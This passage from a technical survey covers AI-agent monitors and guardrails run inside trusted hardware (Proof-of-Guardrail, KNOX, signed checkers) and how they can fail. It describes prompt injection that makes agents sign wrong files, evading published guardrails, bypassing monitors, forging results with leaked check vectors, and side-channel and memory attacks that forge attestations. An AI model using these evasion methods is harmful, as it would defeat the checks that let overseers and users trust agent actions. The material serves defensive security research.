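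Suppose the company in the running example also sells an agent that handles a clinic's bookings and letters. The company promises that a filter examines every message and tool call and blocks improper disclosures of patient data. The filter costs money to run and sometimes blocks harmless messages, so the company has a reason to switch it off, and the clinic couldn't tell if it did. The agent also reads emails from strangers, who may hide instructions in them (prompt injection). The filter has to withstand both the company and the strangers.

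### No way around the checker

*Causality Laundering* (2026) lists three classical requirements for a reference monitor, a program that controls what another program may do. Every action must pass through it (complete mediation), nobody may be able to tamper with it, and people must be able to analyse and test it. An enclave protects the monitor from tampering, and keeping the monitor small makes it easier to analyse. But an enclave doesn't guarantee complete mediation, because the operator controls the network and can give the agent a route to the outside that bypasses the enclave.

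The agent can also open such routes itself. Agents usually call tools through a software framework, so a monitor that checks only the framework can miss code that contacts a website directly. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) intercepts both tool calls made through the framework and direct requests.

The checker can't stop the company from building another route, but the services at the other end can make that route useless. For example, the clinic's record system could accept only requests signed by the checker:

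1. The checker creates a signing key inside its enclave and obtains a quote that covers the public half.
2. The record system examines the quote and stores the public key.
3. The agent proposes an action, and the checker signs the request only if it passes the rules.
4. The record system verifies the signature and rejects everything else.

The company could still run an unfiltered agent, but the record system would ignore it.

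*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) sets out a detailed design of this kind. The service sends a fresh challenge, and the signed reply includes the service's name, the action and a counter that rises with every request. An attacker who captures a request therefore can't reuse it or send it to a different service. The software around the model takes the service's name from the live connection, so a hijacked model can't supply a false one. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so the case for the design is still theoretical.

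In this design, the service also receives the level of protection the hardware gives the key. The highest level is a TEE that isolates and measures the agent's software. The next level is a security chip such as the TPM, found in most PCs, which protects the key but not the software that uses it. A TPM would not be enough for the clinic, because it would sign whatever the company's software sent it.

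In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested a setup in which the agent can't reach the signing key but nothing checks its requests. They planted instructions in documents to make agents sign the wrong file, which worked in 22.2% of 72 trials because the keystore signed any request that came through a valid session. The checker therefore has to hold the key and sign only requests that pass its check.

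Signatures don't cover every action. Many services accept a password or access token from anyone who has it, and the company could keep a copy. Deleting a local file needs no signature. If the output is text for a person to read, the reader's software has to check the signature and treat an unsigned answer as unfiltered.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues, March 2026) lets a developer prove, without revealing the agent, that a public guardrail (a filter for an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions) checked an answer.

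A wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings. AWS Nitro Enclaves measures the wrapper as it loads. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay that the wrapper runs inside the enclave. The relay applies the guardrail to the prompts, tool calls and answers that pass through it. For each answer, the wrapper obtains an attestation containing a hash of the request and the response. The user checks this attestation against the published wrapper.

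The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried two guardrails. The first, Llama Guard 3, is an 8-billion-parameter language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The second, Loki, splits an answer into factual claims and searches the web for evidence about each one.

Besides the changes to the program's code described earlier, they changed a byte of the attestation in 100 trials and the response in another 100, and verification failed every time. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they don't show that an agent couldn't get around the guardrail.

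The enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing an answer, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 27.8% |
| Writing an answer, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Attestation adds about 100 milliseconds. These percentages compare guarded agents inside and outside an enclave. A company that currently runs no guardrail would see a larger slowdown. With Llama Guard 3, its answers would take roughly 3.5 seconds instead of 2.1.

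The enclave also needed a larger server, because Nitro keeps the guardrail's software environment in memory, including a Linux kernel. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a server big enough for the agent alone. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. A clinic could easily afford the higher price, but a hobbyist might not want to pay it.

### A valid proof of a poor check

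In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and only 59% of the content it flagged was actually unsafe. The F1 score combines these two figures:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A perfect guardrail would score 1. Loki did better, catching 81% of false claims, but 29% of the claims it labelled false were true.

A company could therefore supply a valid proof with every answer while nearly half of the unsafe content got through. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise Proof-of-Guardrail as proof of safety. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) make the same point about TEEs in general in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. They write that if an agent has a harmful goal, a TEE "will faithfully execute that flawed behavior".

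Publishing the guardrail's code also lets a dishonest developer study it and build an agent that evades it. Jin and colleagues suggest that users insist on guardrails that other researchers have tested thoroughly. This would help, but even a well-tested guardrail can miss things.

The proof can also be incomplete. In one version, which the researchers demonstrated on the messaging service Telegram, the agent requests its own attestations and the hash leaves out the user's question. Someone could then present a genuine proof for the answer "Yes, that is safe" with a different question.

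### KNOX

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) describes a system for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled test environments that the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up. The regulator wants reliable evidence of what an agent did, and the company wants to keep its model weights secret. The system runs the agent's software in an Intel TDX virtual machine and its models on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

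1. A planner model reads the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. It writes a policy manifest, which lists the expected tool calls in order, the regulations that apply, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) and conditions for stopping.
2. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. It reads emails and web pages, so an attacker may mislead it.
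3. A monitor in the same virtual machine compares each proposed action with the manifest and allows or blocks it.
4. The monitor records the action and its verdict.

The records form a chain. If m_i is the hash of record i, the monitor computes

c_i = H(c_(i−1), i, m_i).

Removing, changing or reordering a record changes the final value. A single TDX quote covers that value and a hash of how the records connect when several agents share the work. Any number of regulators can check the same quote without trusting each other.

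The researchers tested KNOX with 333 simulated tools, which returned placeholder responses, and three executor models with 8 to 14 billion parameters:

| What the monitor checks | How it decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Compares each call's hash with the next expected one | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | Tests for time limits, resource limits and stop signals | 100% | 100% |
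| System calls that reach the monitor | Looks them up in the permitted list | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law | Asks a language model | 81.8% to 100% | 90% to 96% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because comparing two hashes is exact. They show that the monitor enforces the manifest, but they don't measure whether the planner wrote a good one. An agent often has to read something before it can choose its next step, and KNOX would block a sensible step that the planner had not foreseen. Duddu and colleagues accept this limitation because KNOX is for testing, where the share of blocked actions is useful to a regulator. The clinic would probably find KNOX too strict for daily work.

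Even an exact match may not prevent harm. In the paper's example, the manifest fixes the recipient of an email but not the text, so the hash comparison wouldn't detect a message altered by injected instructions.

Tools can also make system calls from inside their own code, where the monitor can't detect them. In a set of 100 cases, KNOX prevented 74% of unauthorised system calls with the monitor alone, and all of them once Linux's own filters also enforced the manifest. However, the TDX quote doesn't directly cover those filters, so a regulator can't use it to confirm that KNOX switched them on. The researchers leave this for future work.

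To check a disclosure against privacy law, the monitor summarises it as five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. US health privacy law may allow a hospital's agent to send lab results to an insurer for payment, but the answer may change if the recipient is a marketing company. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classifies the disclosure as lawful or unlawful.

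| Executor whose disclosures it judged | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The researchers' conclusion that the monitor prevents any deviation across all the models holds only for the fixed checks. The judge let through nearly a fifth of Gemma's unlawful disclosures. The sample was also small, at most 75 cases of each kind, and the researchers counted only cases in which the executor sent the data.

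Building, hashing and signing the records added less than 1% to the running time, taking 18 to 53 milliseconds in runs that lasted from about 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes. Hardware attestation accounted for about 4 milliseconds of this. But the 1% figure excludes the time the judge takes to reach its verdicts and the overhead of running the models in a TEE, which the paper puts at under 7%.

### Fixed rules and language-model judges

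A fixed rule may need only a few lines of code, which an auditor can read, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input. A language model used as a judge takes up about 18 GB if it has 9 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, and nobody can predict what it will do by reading the weights. An attestation can identify the model, but a regulator has to test it to learn how accurate its verdicts are.

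Sambrook and Sovio used both methods in one system. If a person knows in advance exactly which document the agent should sign, the system stores the document's hash before the agent reads anything from outside, then refuses to sign anything else. Comparing the hashes takes less than a millisecond. With this rule and the key out of the agent's reach, none of 144 attacks succeeded, compared with 18.1% without the protections. The system blocked none of the legitimate tasks that the agents attempted.

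Their language-model judge was much less reliable. It blocked all 60 attempts to substitute an obviously unrelated document, but none of the 60 in which the attacker disguised the substitution. It also added about a second to each request and limited the system to roughly 0.8 requests per second, compared with about 20 for the fixed rules. The researchers describe the judge as "never load-bearing". It saves people from reviewing crude attacks, but a person still has to approve the signature if nobody has approved the document in advance.

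Fixed rules only work for requirements that people can specify. "Send lab results only to addresses on this list" is easy to check, but "Disclose no more than necessary" requires judgement, so a clinic that wants to enforce the second rule needs a person or a model to apply it.

A judge can also create a lot of work for staff if violations are rare. Suppose the clinic's agent makes 1,000 disclosures, 10 of them unlawful, and the judge performs as it did with Gemma. It would block about 8 of the 10 unlawful disclosures and 74 of the 990 lawful ones. About nine in ten of the blocked messages would be lawful, so staff who reviewed them might stop reading them carefully.

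Fixed monitors also allow mathematical proof. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent that may obey injected instructions with a reference agent that never does. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor. Suppose the user asks the first agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If that agent meets Dongol's standard, an injected instruction can't make it send a second payment or delete the email, because the reference agent would never do either.

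The standard permits a payment to a fraudster, because the reference agent would also pay a fraudster named on an invoice. So even a monitor that has been proved correct does not protect the clinic against a forged invoice. Dongol's proofs are machine-checked and also cover programs split between an enclave and its host.

One of Dongol's examples is a program on OP-TEE that issues one-time passwords. If it keeps its counter in a Normal World file, an attacker can roll back the file and make the program issue the same password twice. A checker that enforced a daily spending limit would also need protection against rollback.

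### Code and models outside the measurement

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the unmeasured agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. OpenClaw can run commands, so a malicious agent might try to alter the guardrail from inside. The measurement would stay the same, as with a hijacked SGX checker. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and other non-executable material from the developer. The wrapper would still have to stop the agent from running harmful commands of its own.

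*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that separates agents more firmly from the software that enforces policy. It does this with privilege levels built into the processor, so a hijacked agent can't overwrite the rules. Omega runs on AMD SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, and uses an H100 for the models. It also hashes each agent, model and prompt and adds the hashes to the agent's attested identity. This lets customers detect that the company has changed a prompt, even though they can't read the prompt itself.

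The clinic could instead put only the checker and its key in an enclave and leave the agent outside. The checker would treat every request as hostile, so the agent's code would not need measuring. But the company could read patient data, because the agent would handle it in unprotected memory.

Calls to outside models are a bigger problem for Proof-of-Guardrail. In the tests, both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a commercial service. The wrapper can prove which service it contacted, but not which model that service ran. If the service replaced Llama Guard 3 with a cheaper model, every proof would still be valid. The user would still face the problem of model substitution, but would have to trust a different company not to do it. The outside services can also read whatever the wrapper sends them, which could include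 patient data.

KNOX avoids this by running its judge on the protected GPU and recording a hash of the judge's weights. A regulator can then test the same judge on other cases.

### What fits on cheaper hardware

KNOX needs a processor that protects virtual machines, a GPU with its own protection and a Linux kernel that can filter system calls, so it cannot run on phones or microcontrollers. Proof-of-Guardrail ran on an ordinary cloud server without a GPU, but only because its models ran elsewhere. Moving Llama Guard 3 into the enclave would take about 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter and make each check much slower.

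Checking fixed rules takes far fewer resources. Sambrook and Sovio's system took about 350 milliseconds to check and sign a request with a TPM, and 10 milliseconds with a software keystore. The TPM version is fast enough to approve payments or documents, but not to sign hundreds of messages per second. But their rules ran as ordinary software, and they assumed that nobody had compromised the operating system. To resist tampering by the company, the rules would have to run inside an enclave or a TrustZone Secure World. A short list of permitted actions and a signing key would probably fit even in the 64 KB of secure memory on VECODI's test board.

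Protecting a complete agent on a phone is harder. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) consider TrustZone a poor fit because it limits memory and outside developers' access. They put the agent, its model and other companies' apps in separate CCA realms. On a development board that imitates CCA, this added less than 5.15% to running time. AgenTEE keeps each component's secrets from the others and from the phone's operating system, but it doesn't check whether an action is acceptable. A rule-based checker could run in its own realm once phones with CCA are on sale.

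## What side channels reveal and when that breaks a check

A checker in an enclave shares the processor's caches and power supply with the host, and the operating system decides when the checker runs and which memory it gets. The host can therefore learn about the checker's work without reading its memory. A side channel is any trace, such as timing, memory accesses or power use, that carries such information. An operator who learns the checker's signing key or the secret vector in its matrix check this way can get false results accepted.

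Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't limit what the program leaks, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels from EVOLVE's threat model. Chip makers mostly leave the problem to programmers. *SGAxe* quotes Intel as saying that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer".

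### Page faults and cache timing

The operating system manages an SGX enclave's page tables, so it can mark a page as unavailable. When the enclave next tries to use that page, the processor stops it and reports the page to the operating system. By doing this repeatedly, a malicious operating system can record the order in which the enclave uses its 4 KB pages. If a program runs code on one page when a bit of its key is 1 and on another page when the bit is 0, this record reveals the key.

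TDX keeps the corresponding page tables away from the hypervisor, but *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hypervisor can still detect when a protected virtual machine tries to use a page. It does this by having the TDX Module block the page, a function used, for instance, when moving a virtual machine to another server. Many protected virtual machines never need this function, so the paper suggests that Intel let customers turn it off.

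Cache timing reveals memory use in finer detail. A cache keeps recently used memory close to the processor in 64-byte lines, which the processor can reach faster than the rest of memory. By measuring access times, the host can work out which lines the enclave has used. Some implementations of AES encryption look up values in tables at positions that depend on the key, so the pattern of lines reveals the key. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) recovered an AES key from a TDX virtual machine after observing 8,986 encryptions.

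According to Schulze and colleagues, only different hardware or disabling the caches can fully prevent cache attacks, and disabling them usually makes programs too slow. Hornetz and colleagues propose changing the hardware so that the cache can hold separate copies of a line for the host and the virtual machine. This would stop two of their methods.

They combined page and cache observations to read the questions that users sent to a language model. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each one in a table. The position of the table entry reveals the token. The researchers ran two small models inside a TDX virtual machine and watched each prompt once:

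| What the host recovered | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| US Social Security numbers recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Complete credit card details recovered exactly | 79.2% | 93.6% |

For Llama, finding the table entries in memory took about six hours, but the host only had to do this once each time the program started. The models had a billion parameters each and ran entirely on the CPU. Moving the model to a protected GPU probably wouldn't help, because tokenizers typically run on the CPU.

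### Counting instructions

A host that controls the timer can single-step an enclave, interrupting it after every instruction. By counting the steps, the host can tell which branch a program took, even if both branches are on the same memory page.

Suppose a program compares a secret 16-byte code with a guess and stops at the first wrong byte. The more bytes the guess gets right before that point, the more instructions the program runs. An attacker who can count the instructions can find the code one byte at a time, with at most 256 guesses per byte and 4,096 in total. Without the count, the attacker might have to try all 2¹²⁸ possible codes.

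Intel's defence for SGX is AEX-Notify, which runs a handler inside the enclave after each interruption. The handler loads whatever the next instruction needs, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for the host to interrupt it reliably. It also adds a delay at random. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need to interrupt the enclave after exactly one instruction each time. If one branch is longer than the other, it tends to produce more interruptions, and the attacker can average over many runs or adjust the timing until the difference shows up in a single run.

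Researchers recovered a signing key for ECDSA, a common signature method, from an enclave that used AEX-Notify. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret random number, and someone who learns a little about that number in enough signatures can calculate the key. The attack is a serious problem for a checker that signs thousands of verdicts. It requires simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. The operator controls that setting, so the customer would need evidence that it is off.

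Intel gave TDX a different defence, and an improved version stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time. Rauscher and colleagues then found they could predict and manipulate the defence. They achieved over 99.99% accuracy, more than attackers had managed without it.

TrustZone has the same weakness. On larger ARM processors, *Load-Step* describes recovering a full RSA key in 7.5 seconds from a single run of the cryptographic library Mbed TLS. (RSA is another signature and encryption method.) The security company NCC Group used precise cache attacks to extract ECDSA keys from Qualcomm's TrustZone system. In *M-Step*, Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues (2026) built a single-stepping tool for microcontrollers and found previously unknown flaws in the latest Mbed TLS, which let them recover full RSA keys from one run.

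VECODI, the system for proving predictions on a microcontroller, blocks interrupts while the model runs, which should prevent single-stepping. But it turns interrupts back on before it signs the result. If the signing code has branches that depend on the key, the camera's manager might be able to recover the key.

Firmware that controls interrupts can offer more protection. Schulze and colleagues note that their system for running SGX programs on ARM could disable troublesome interrupts or delay them by a random amount.

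### Foreshadow and stolen attestation keys

Processors save time through speculative execution, which means starting work before determining whether it should be done. For example, a processor may begin using data before it finishes checking permissions, then cancel the work if the check fails. The cancelled work can leave traces in the cache, which an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses.

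The early speculative attacks on SGX worked only if the enclave's own code contained certain vulnerable patterns, which programmers could in principle remove. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that exploited a processor flaw to read enclave data from the cache, where SGX doesn't encrypt it. This attack needed no flaw in the enclave's code and worked even when the enclave wasn't running.

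The researchers used the flaw to steal the key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign quotes. They could then produce valid quotes for code that they fully controlled outside SGX. With such a key, the company in the running example could sign a pass for any answer without starting the checker. The customer would still see the right measurement, the right challenge and a valid signature.

One stolen key affected everyone because Intel had made the signatures anonymous to protect users' privacy. A customer couldn't tell which machine had signed a quote, so they couldn't reject quotes from the compromised machine alone. Van Bulck and colleagues said the extracted keys affected millions of devices.

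Fixing Foreshadow took updates to both software and microcode. A customer can use the version numbers in a quote to reject machines without such updates, but this works only if the updates stop the leak. In 2020, the SGAxe attack recovered attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation server still trusted, as The Hacker News (2020) reported.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. These processors derive a different signing key for each firmware version from one secret seed, so that a break in old firmware shouldn't expose the newer keys. Shen and Qin used a flaw in old firmware to extract the seed, and one of their two methods recovered it bit by bit through a side channel. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, so checking the version number would not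 protect the customer.

### Power readings

A processor's energy use depends slightly on the data it handles. For instance, multiplying by a number with many 1 bits takes a different amount of energy from multiplying by a number with few. Intel processors include an energy meter that software can read, and Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used it to attack SGX in *PLATYPUS*. They recovered an RSA key within 100 minutes. An AES key took 26 hours when the machine was doing little else and 277 hours under realistic conditions.

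Oberhuber (2025) explains in lecture slides that a one-line change to Linux stopped ordinary programs from reading the meter. This didn't protect SGX, which has to withstand a malicious operating system, so Intel also updated its microcode to give less precise readings.

However, servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to monitor the machine remotely. In *OOPS!*, Mishra, Arya and colleagues found that this controller could still get precise energy readings. They used these readings to recover AES keys from TDX and, assuming the attacker could also single-step the enclave, RSA keys from SGX. Intel told them attacks through the management controller were out of scope for this generation of SGX and TDX. In the running example, the controller belongs to the operator.

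Many microcontrollers have a built-in converter that measures voltages, normally for reading sensors. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes how O'Flynn and Dewar used one from the Normal World to measure the chip's own supply voltage while the Secure World encrypted data. The measurements were enough to attack the encryption key without attaching any equipment. *On-Device Power Analysis Across Hardware* mentions an Arm design, the M35P, with protection against such attacks, but a cheap sensor may well use a chip without it.

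### Who has to stop the leaks

In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh expected Intel's updates to eventually make SGX secure enough for Slalom. Updates have fixed specific vulnerabilities, including Foreshadow, but attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show that SGX, TDX and TrustZone can all still leak keys.

Chip makers don't promise to prevent this. In response to Hornetz and colleagues' work, Intel said in its announcement *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks by following Intel's guidance. AMD, in a statement also titled *TDXRay*, called the techniques known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP.

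Intel advises writing programs so that their memory accesses don't depend on secrets, and such programs would leak nothing to this attack. But most existing software wasn't written this way, and the main attraction of TDX is that customers can run existing software without rewriting it. Intel's advice is much more practical for a checker of a few thousand lines than for an entire inference server.

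### Which of a checker's values must stay secret

Some checkers have almost nothing to leak. Suppose the checker's code is public and it compares the GPU's results with weights that the company already has. Even a complete record of its memory accesses would tell the company nothing new about those weights or results. The values that do need protection don't all need it for the same length of time:

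| Value | How long it must stay secret | What the operator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | As long as customers accept signatures from it | Sign false verdicts without running the checker |
| Stored vectors s and Ws | As long as the checker uses them | Construct false results that pass |
| Freshly drawn random vector | Until the GPU's answer is fixed | Construct false results that pass |
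| Choice of answers to re-run | Until the company has committed to all its answers | Cheat only on the others |
| Random challenge in an interactive proof | Until the prover has sent its formula for that round | Send a false formula that is right at the chosen point |
| Customer's private question | Permanently | Read it, although the check still works |
| Weights that belong to somebody else | Permanently | Copy the model, although the check still works |

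The random challenge that a customer sends with a request for a quote must be new and unpredictable, but it doesn't have to be secret, because it passes through the operator's machine anyway.

### A leaked check vector

The matrix check with stored values tests whether y·s = x·(Ws), where y is the GPU's output. Suppose the correct output is y = (10, 8, 5) and the secret vector is s = (2, 3, 1). Then

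y·s = 10×2 + 8×3 + 5×1 = 49,

and x·(Ws) is also 49. If s leaks, the operator can look for an error that has no effect on the total. One such error is e = (1, −1, 1), because

e·s = 1×2 − 1×3 + 1×1 = 0.

Adding e to the output gives (11, 7, 6), and 11×2 + 7×3 + 6×1 is still 49, so the checker accepts the false output every time. The small soundness error calculated earlier no longer applies.

In a layer with 8,192 outputs, an operator who knew the secret vector s could set 8,191 of them to any false values and adjust the last one so that the total still matched. Slalom checks twice with different vectors, but this would barely help if both leaked, because the operator would only need to adjust two outputs instead of one.

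Even a partial leak can be enough to break the check. If the operator learns only that the first two entries of s are 2 and 3, it can add (3, −2, 0), because 3×2 − 2×3 = 0. With two check vectors, it would need to know three entries of each. The operator could use leaked entries of Ws in a similar way.

A stored s is also a good target for power analysis. The attacks on AES keys compared many measurements taken with the same key and different data. The matrix check likewise combines the same s with thousands of different outputs, all known to the operator. The conditions for the method used by Lipp and colleagues therefore seem to be present, although they did not attack a matrix check.

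Reused secrets can also leak without any side channel. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* shows that an attacker can recover the hidden values in systems that reuse precomputed secrets, even if the TEE itself leaks nothing. Each query gives the attacker more linear equations, and after enough queries the attacker can solve them.

### Drawing the vector after the answer

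The checker can instead copy the GPU's output into the enclave before it draws s. Suppose it has stored the false output (11, 7, 6) and then draws s = (4, 1, 2). The correct output gives 10×4 + 8×1 + 5×2 = 58 and the false one gives 11×4 + 7×1 + 6×2 = 63, so the check fails. If the operator learns s afterward, it can work out which error would have passed but can no longer change the output, so the checker could even publish s with its verdict.

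The checker must use only its own copy, as with other data from the host. The random number generator's internal state must also stay secret, because someone who knows it may be able to predict the next s.

A fresh s saves work only in the batch check, which tests many outputs together. A busy company could send its answers immediately and have the checker test them in batches of 1,000. Customers would get their verdicts a little later, but a leak of s after the check wouldn't matter.

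The same applies to Maverick. If an enclave ran Maverick's check with the encoded weights in ordinary memory, the host would see which parts the enclave read, but only after the GPU had committed to its answer.

A checker could avoid having its own signing key by requesting a hardware quote for every verdict, but the customer would still rely on the processor's attestation key, which the Foreshadow attack extracted. Alternatively, the checker could create a new signing key each time it starts. A stolen key would then be useful only until the next restart, provided customers stop accepting the old key at that point.

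### Constant-time code

Programmers can prevent many of these leaks with constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret values are. Suppose a program has to choose a if a secret bit m is 1, and b if it is 0. An ordinary program would branch, but a constant-time program calculates

b + m × (a − b),

which gives the right answer in both cases with the same steps. To look up a secret position in a table, the simplest constant-time method is to read every entry and keep only the one it needs.

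Reading a whole table is slow if the table is large. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's table with a data structure that hides which entry the program is looking up. Lookups took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds per token, little compared with the time a language model takes to answer. *OTRO* (2026) explores another way to hide these lookups.

Constant-time source code doesn't always compile to a constant-time program. Dutly and colleagues point out that compilers can add branches that the programmer tried to avoid. So an auditor has to examine the compiled program too. Rodrigues and colleagues found flaws in Mbed TLS, which suggests that even well-known libraries need this check.

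Constant-time code also doesn't stop power attacks, because the data affects energy use even when the instructions are always the same. The AES key that Lipp and colleagues recovered was being used by Intel's special AES instructions, which don't need lookup tables. Tracking data inside the processor doesn't solve the problem either. Allaqband and colleagues say that their modified processor, KingsGuard, doesn't prevent timing attacks by itself, although they combined it with a separate cache defence.

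### Regular arithmetic and irregular choices

Matrix arithmetic is naturally close to constant-time. An ordinary matrix product uses every weight in the same order regardless of the input, and computing y·s takes the same number of steps for any s. Care is needed mainly in the arithmetic modulo p. A common shortcut subtracts p only if the result is too large, which adds a branch that depends on the secret. The formula for choosing between a and b avoids that branch with little extra computation.

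VeriAttn's check of exponentials needs more care because it raises numbers to secret powers. The usual method does an extra multiplication for each bit of the power that is 1, so counting instructions could reveal the power. Older RSA software has the same weakness. A checker can avoid this by doing the extra multiplication every time and discarding the result when it isn't needed.

The behavior of other parts of an AI system depends much more on the data. The path through a decision tree depends on the input, and *TrEEStealer* (2026) shows that an attacker can use side channels to steal such a model from an enclave. Some language-model software saves time by skipping calculations that would contribute little to the answer. Which calculations it skips depends on the text, and *SparSEEty* (2026) describes extracting tokens from such systems. Working without a TEE, Gao, Hu and colleagues found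 in *I Know What You Said* (2025) that cache activity during ordinary language-model inference could reveal both the user's text and the model's reply.

Choosing the next token can also leak information. A simple program adds up the token probabilities until the total passes a random number, so an observer who can count the steps can tell which token it chose. Going through the whole vocabulary every time would prevent this. For Llama 3.2 that takes about 128,000 steps, far fewer than the 67 million multiplications needed to multiply a vector by a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix.

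Hiding which answers a checker re-runs adds much more overhead. The enclave has to load the records for the answers in its sample, and the host can see which ones it loads. Reading every record would hide which ones it needs, but the host might still tell from the timing when the enclave was re-running an answer. Letting the host see the sample is simpler, as long as the company has already committed to every answer the checker could choose.

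## Attacks that alter execution or forge attestations

An operator who can't learn a checker's secrets by watching it may still change what the checker does, or convince a customer that the checker ran when it didn't. The risk is unusually high because the company under suspicion often owns the server. The company can then open the case, replace the memory modules, choose the startup firmware and try again whenever an attempt fails.

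A forged attestation is the most damaging result of these attacks. A company that stole a valid signing key, as in the Foreshadow attack, could send every customer a false "pass" from a computer without a TEE until somebody discovered the theft.

Instead of stealing the key, the company could tamper with where the hardware stores a program's measurement, so that genuine hardware signs a false statement. Unlike a stolen key, which works anywhere, this attack works only on the machine that the company tampered with.

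### Memory attacks from BadRAM to TEE.fail

A server's processor encrypts a TEE's memory, but the data sits on removable modules outside the processor. Between late 2024 and late 2025, researchers published four attacks on this external memory.

**BadRAM** exploits the way a memory module reports its size when the server starts. Shen and Qin explain that the attack makes a module report twice its real capacity. This creates the aliasing described earlier for SGX and lets a malicious hypervisor bypass the access checks. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek.

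The attack worked on AMD's SEV-SNP and could forge its attestation reports. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3015*, a server maker's summary of AMD's bulletin, lists the third and fourth generations of EPYC processors as affected. The attacker needs physical access, control over BIOS updates, or administrator-level access to a machine whose memory modules don't follow the standard, so some operators could carry out the attack without opening the case.

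SGX and TDX on servers already searched for aliased addresses at startup. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD has since added a similar search, and its attestation reports show whether the search took place.

**Battering RAM** evades those searches with an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and a memory module. The interposer behaves normally until the searches finish, then redirects some memory traffic once the server is running. According to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, it costs less than 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

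The device works with DDR4, the older of the two memory standards now common in servers. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the device let the researchers read and write any SGX enclave memory in plaintext and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. With that access, the company could change the checker's verdict from "fail" to "pass" or replace the stored hash of the 70-billion-parameter model. The checker's measurement would stay the same, because SGX fixed it before the program started.

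**WireTap** also uses a DDR4 interposer, but only to record traffic. According to Intel, the researchers used repetitions in server SGX's deterministic encryption to build a dictionary of encrypted values. They recovered an SGX attestation key, which let them forge quotes. Keysight puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000.

*TEE.fail* extended this method to DDR5, the newer memory standard, and to more kinds of TEE. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes.

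Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted the enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. They extracted the enclave's key from a server that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. A customer who compared the version numbers in a forged quote with Intel's list would have found nothing wrong.

They also recovered signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code running in a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Constant-time code hides which addresses a program uses, but it doesn't stop repeated data from producing repeated encrypted values.

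A carefully written checker therefore offers little protection against TEE.fail, because even if the checker leaked nothing, the operator could take the key from Intel's enclave on the same server. Protecting only Intel's enclave wouldn't be enough either. In a test on Secret, a blockchain system that uses SGX, the researchers took a private key from the application's enclave, and they could have taken a checker's signing key in the same way.

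### DDRop and lost writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that changes the contents of DDR5 memory. Its parts cost $159, and technicians can install it in minutes. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

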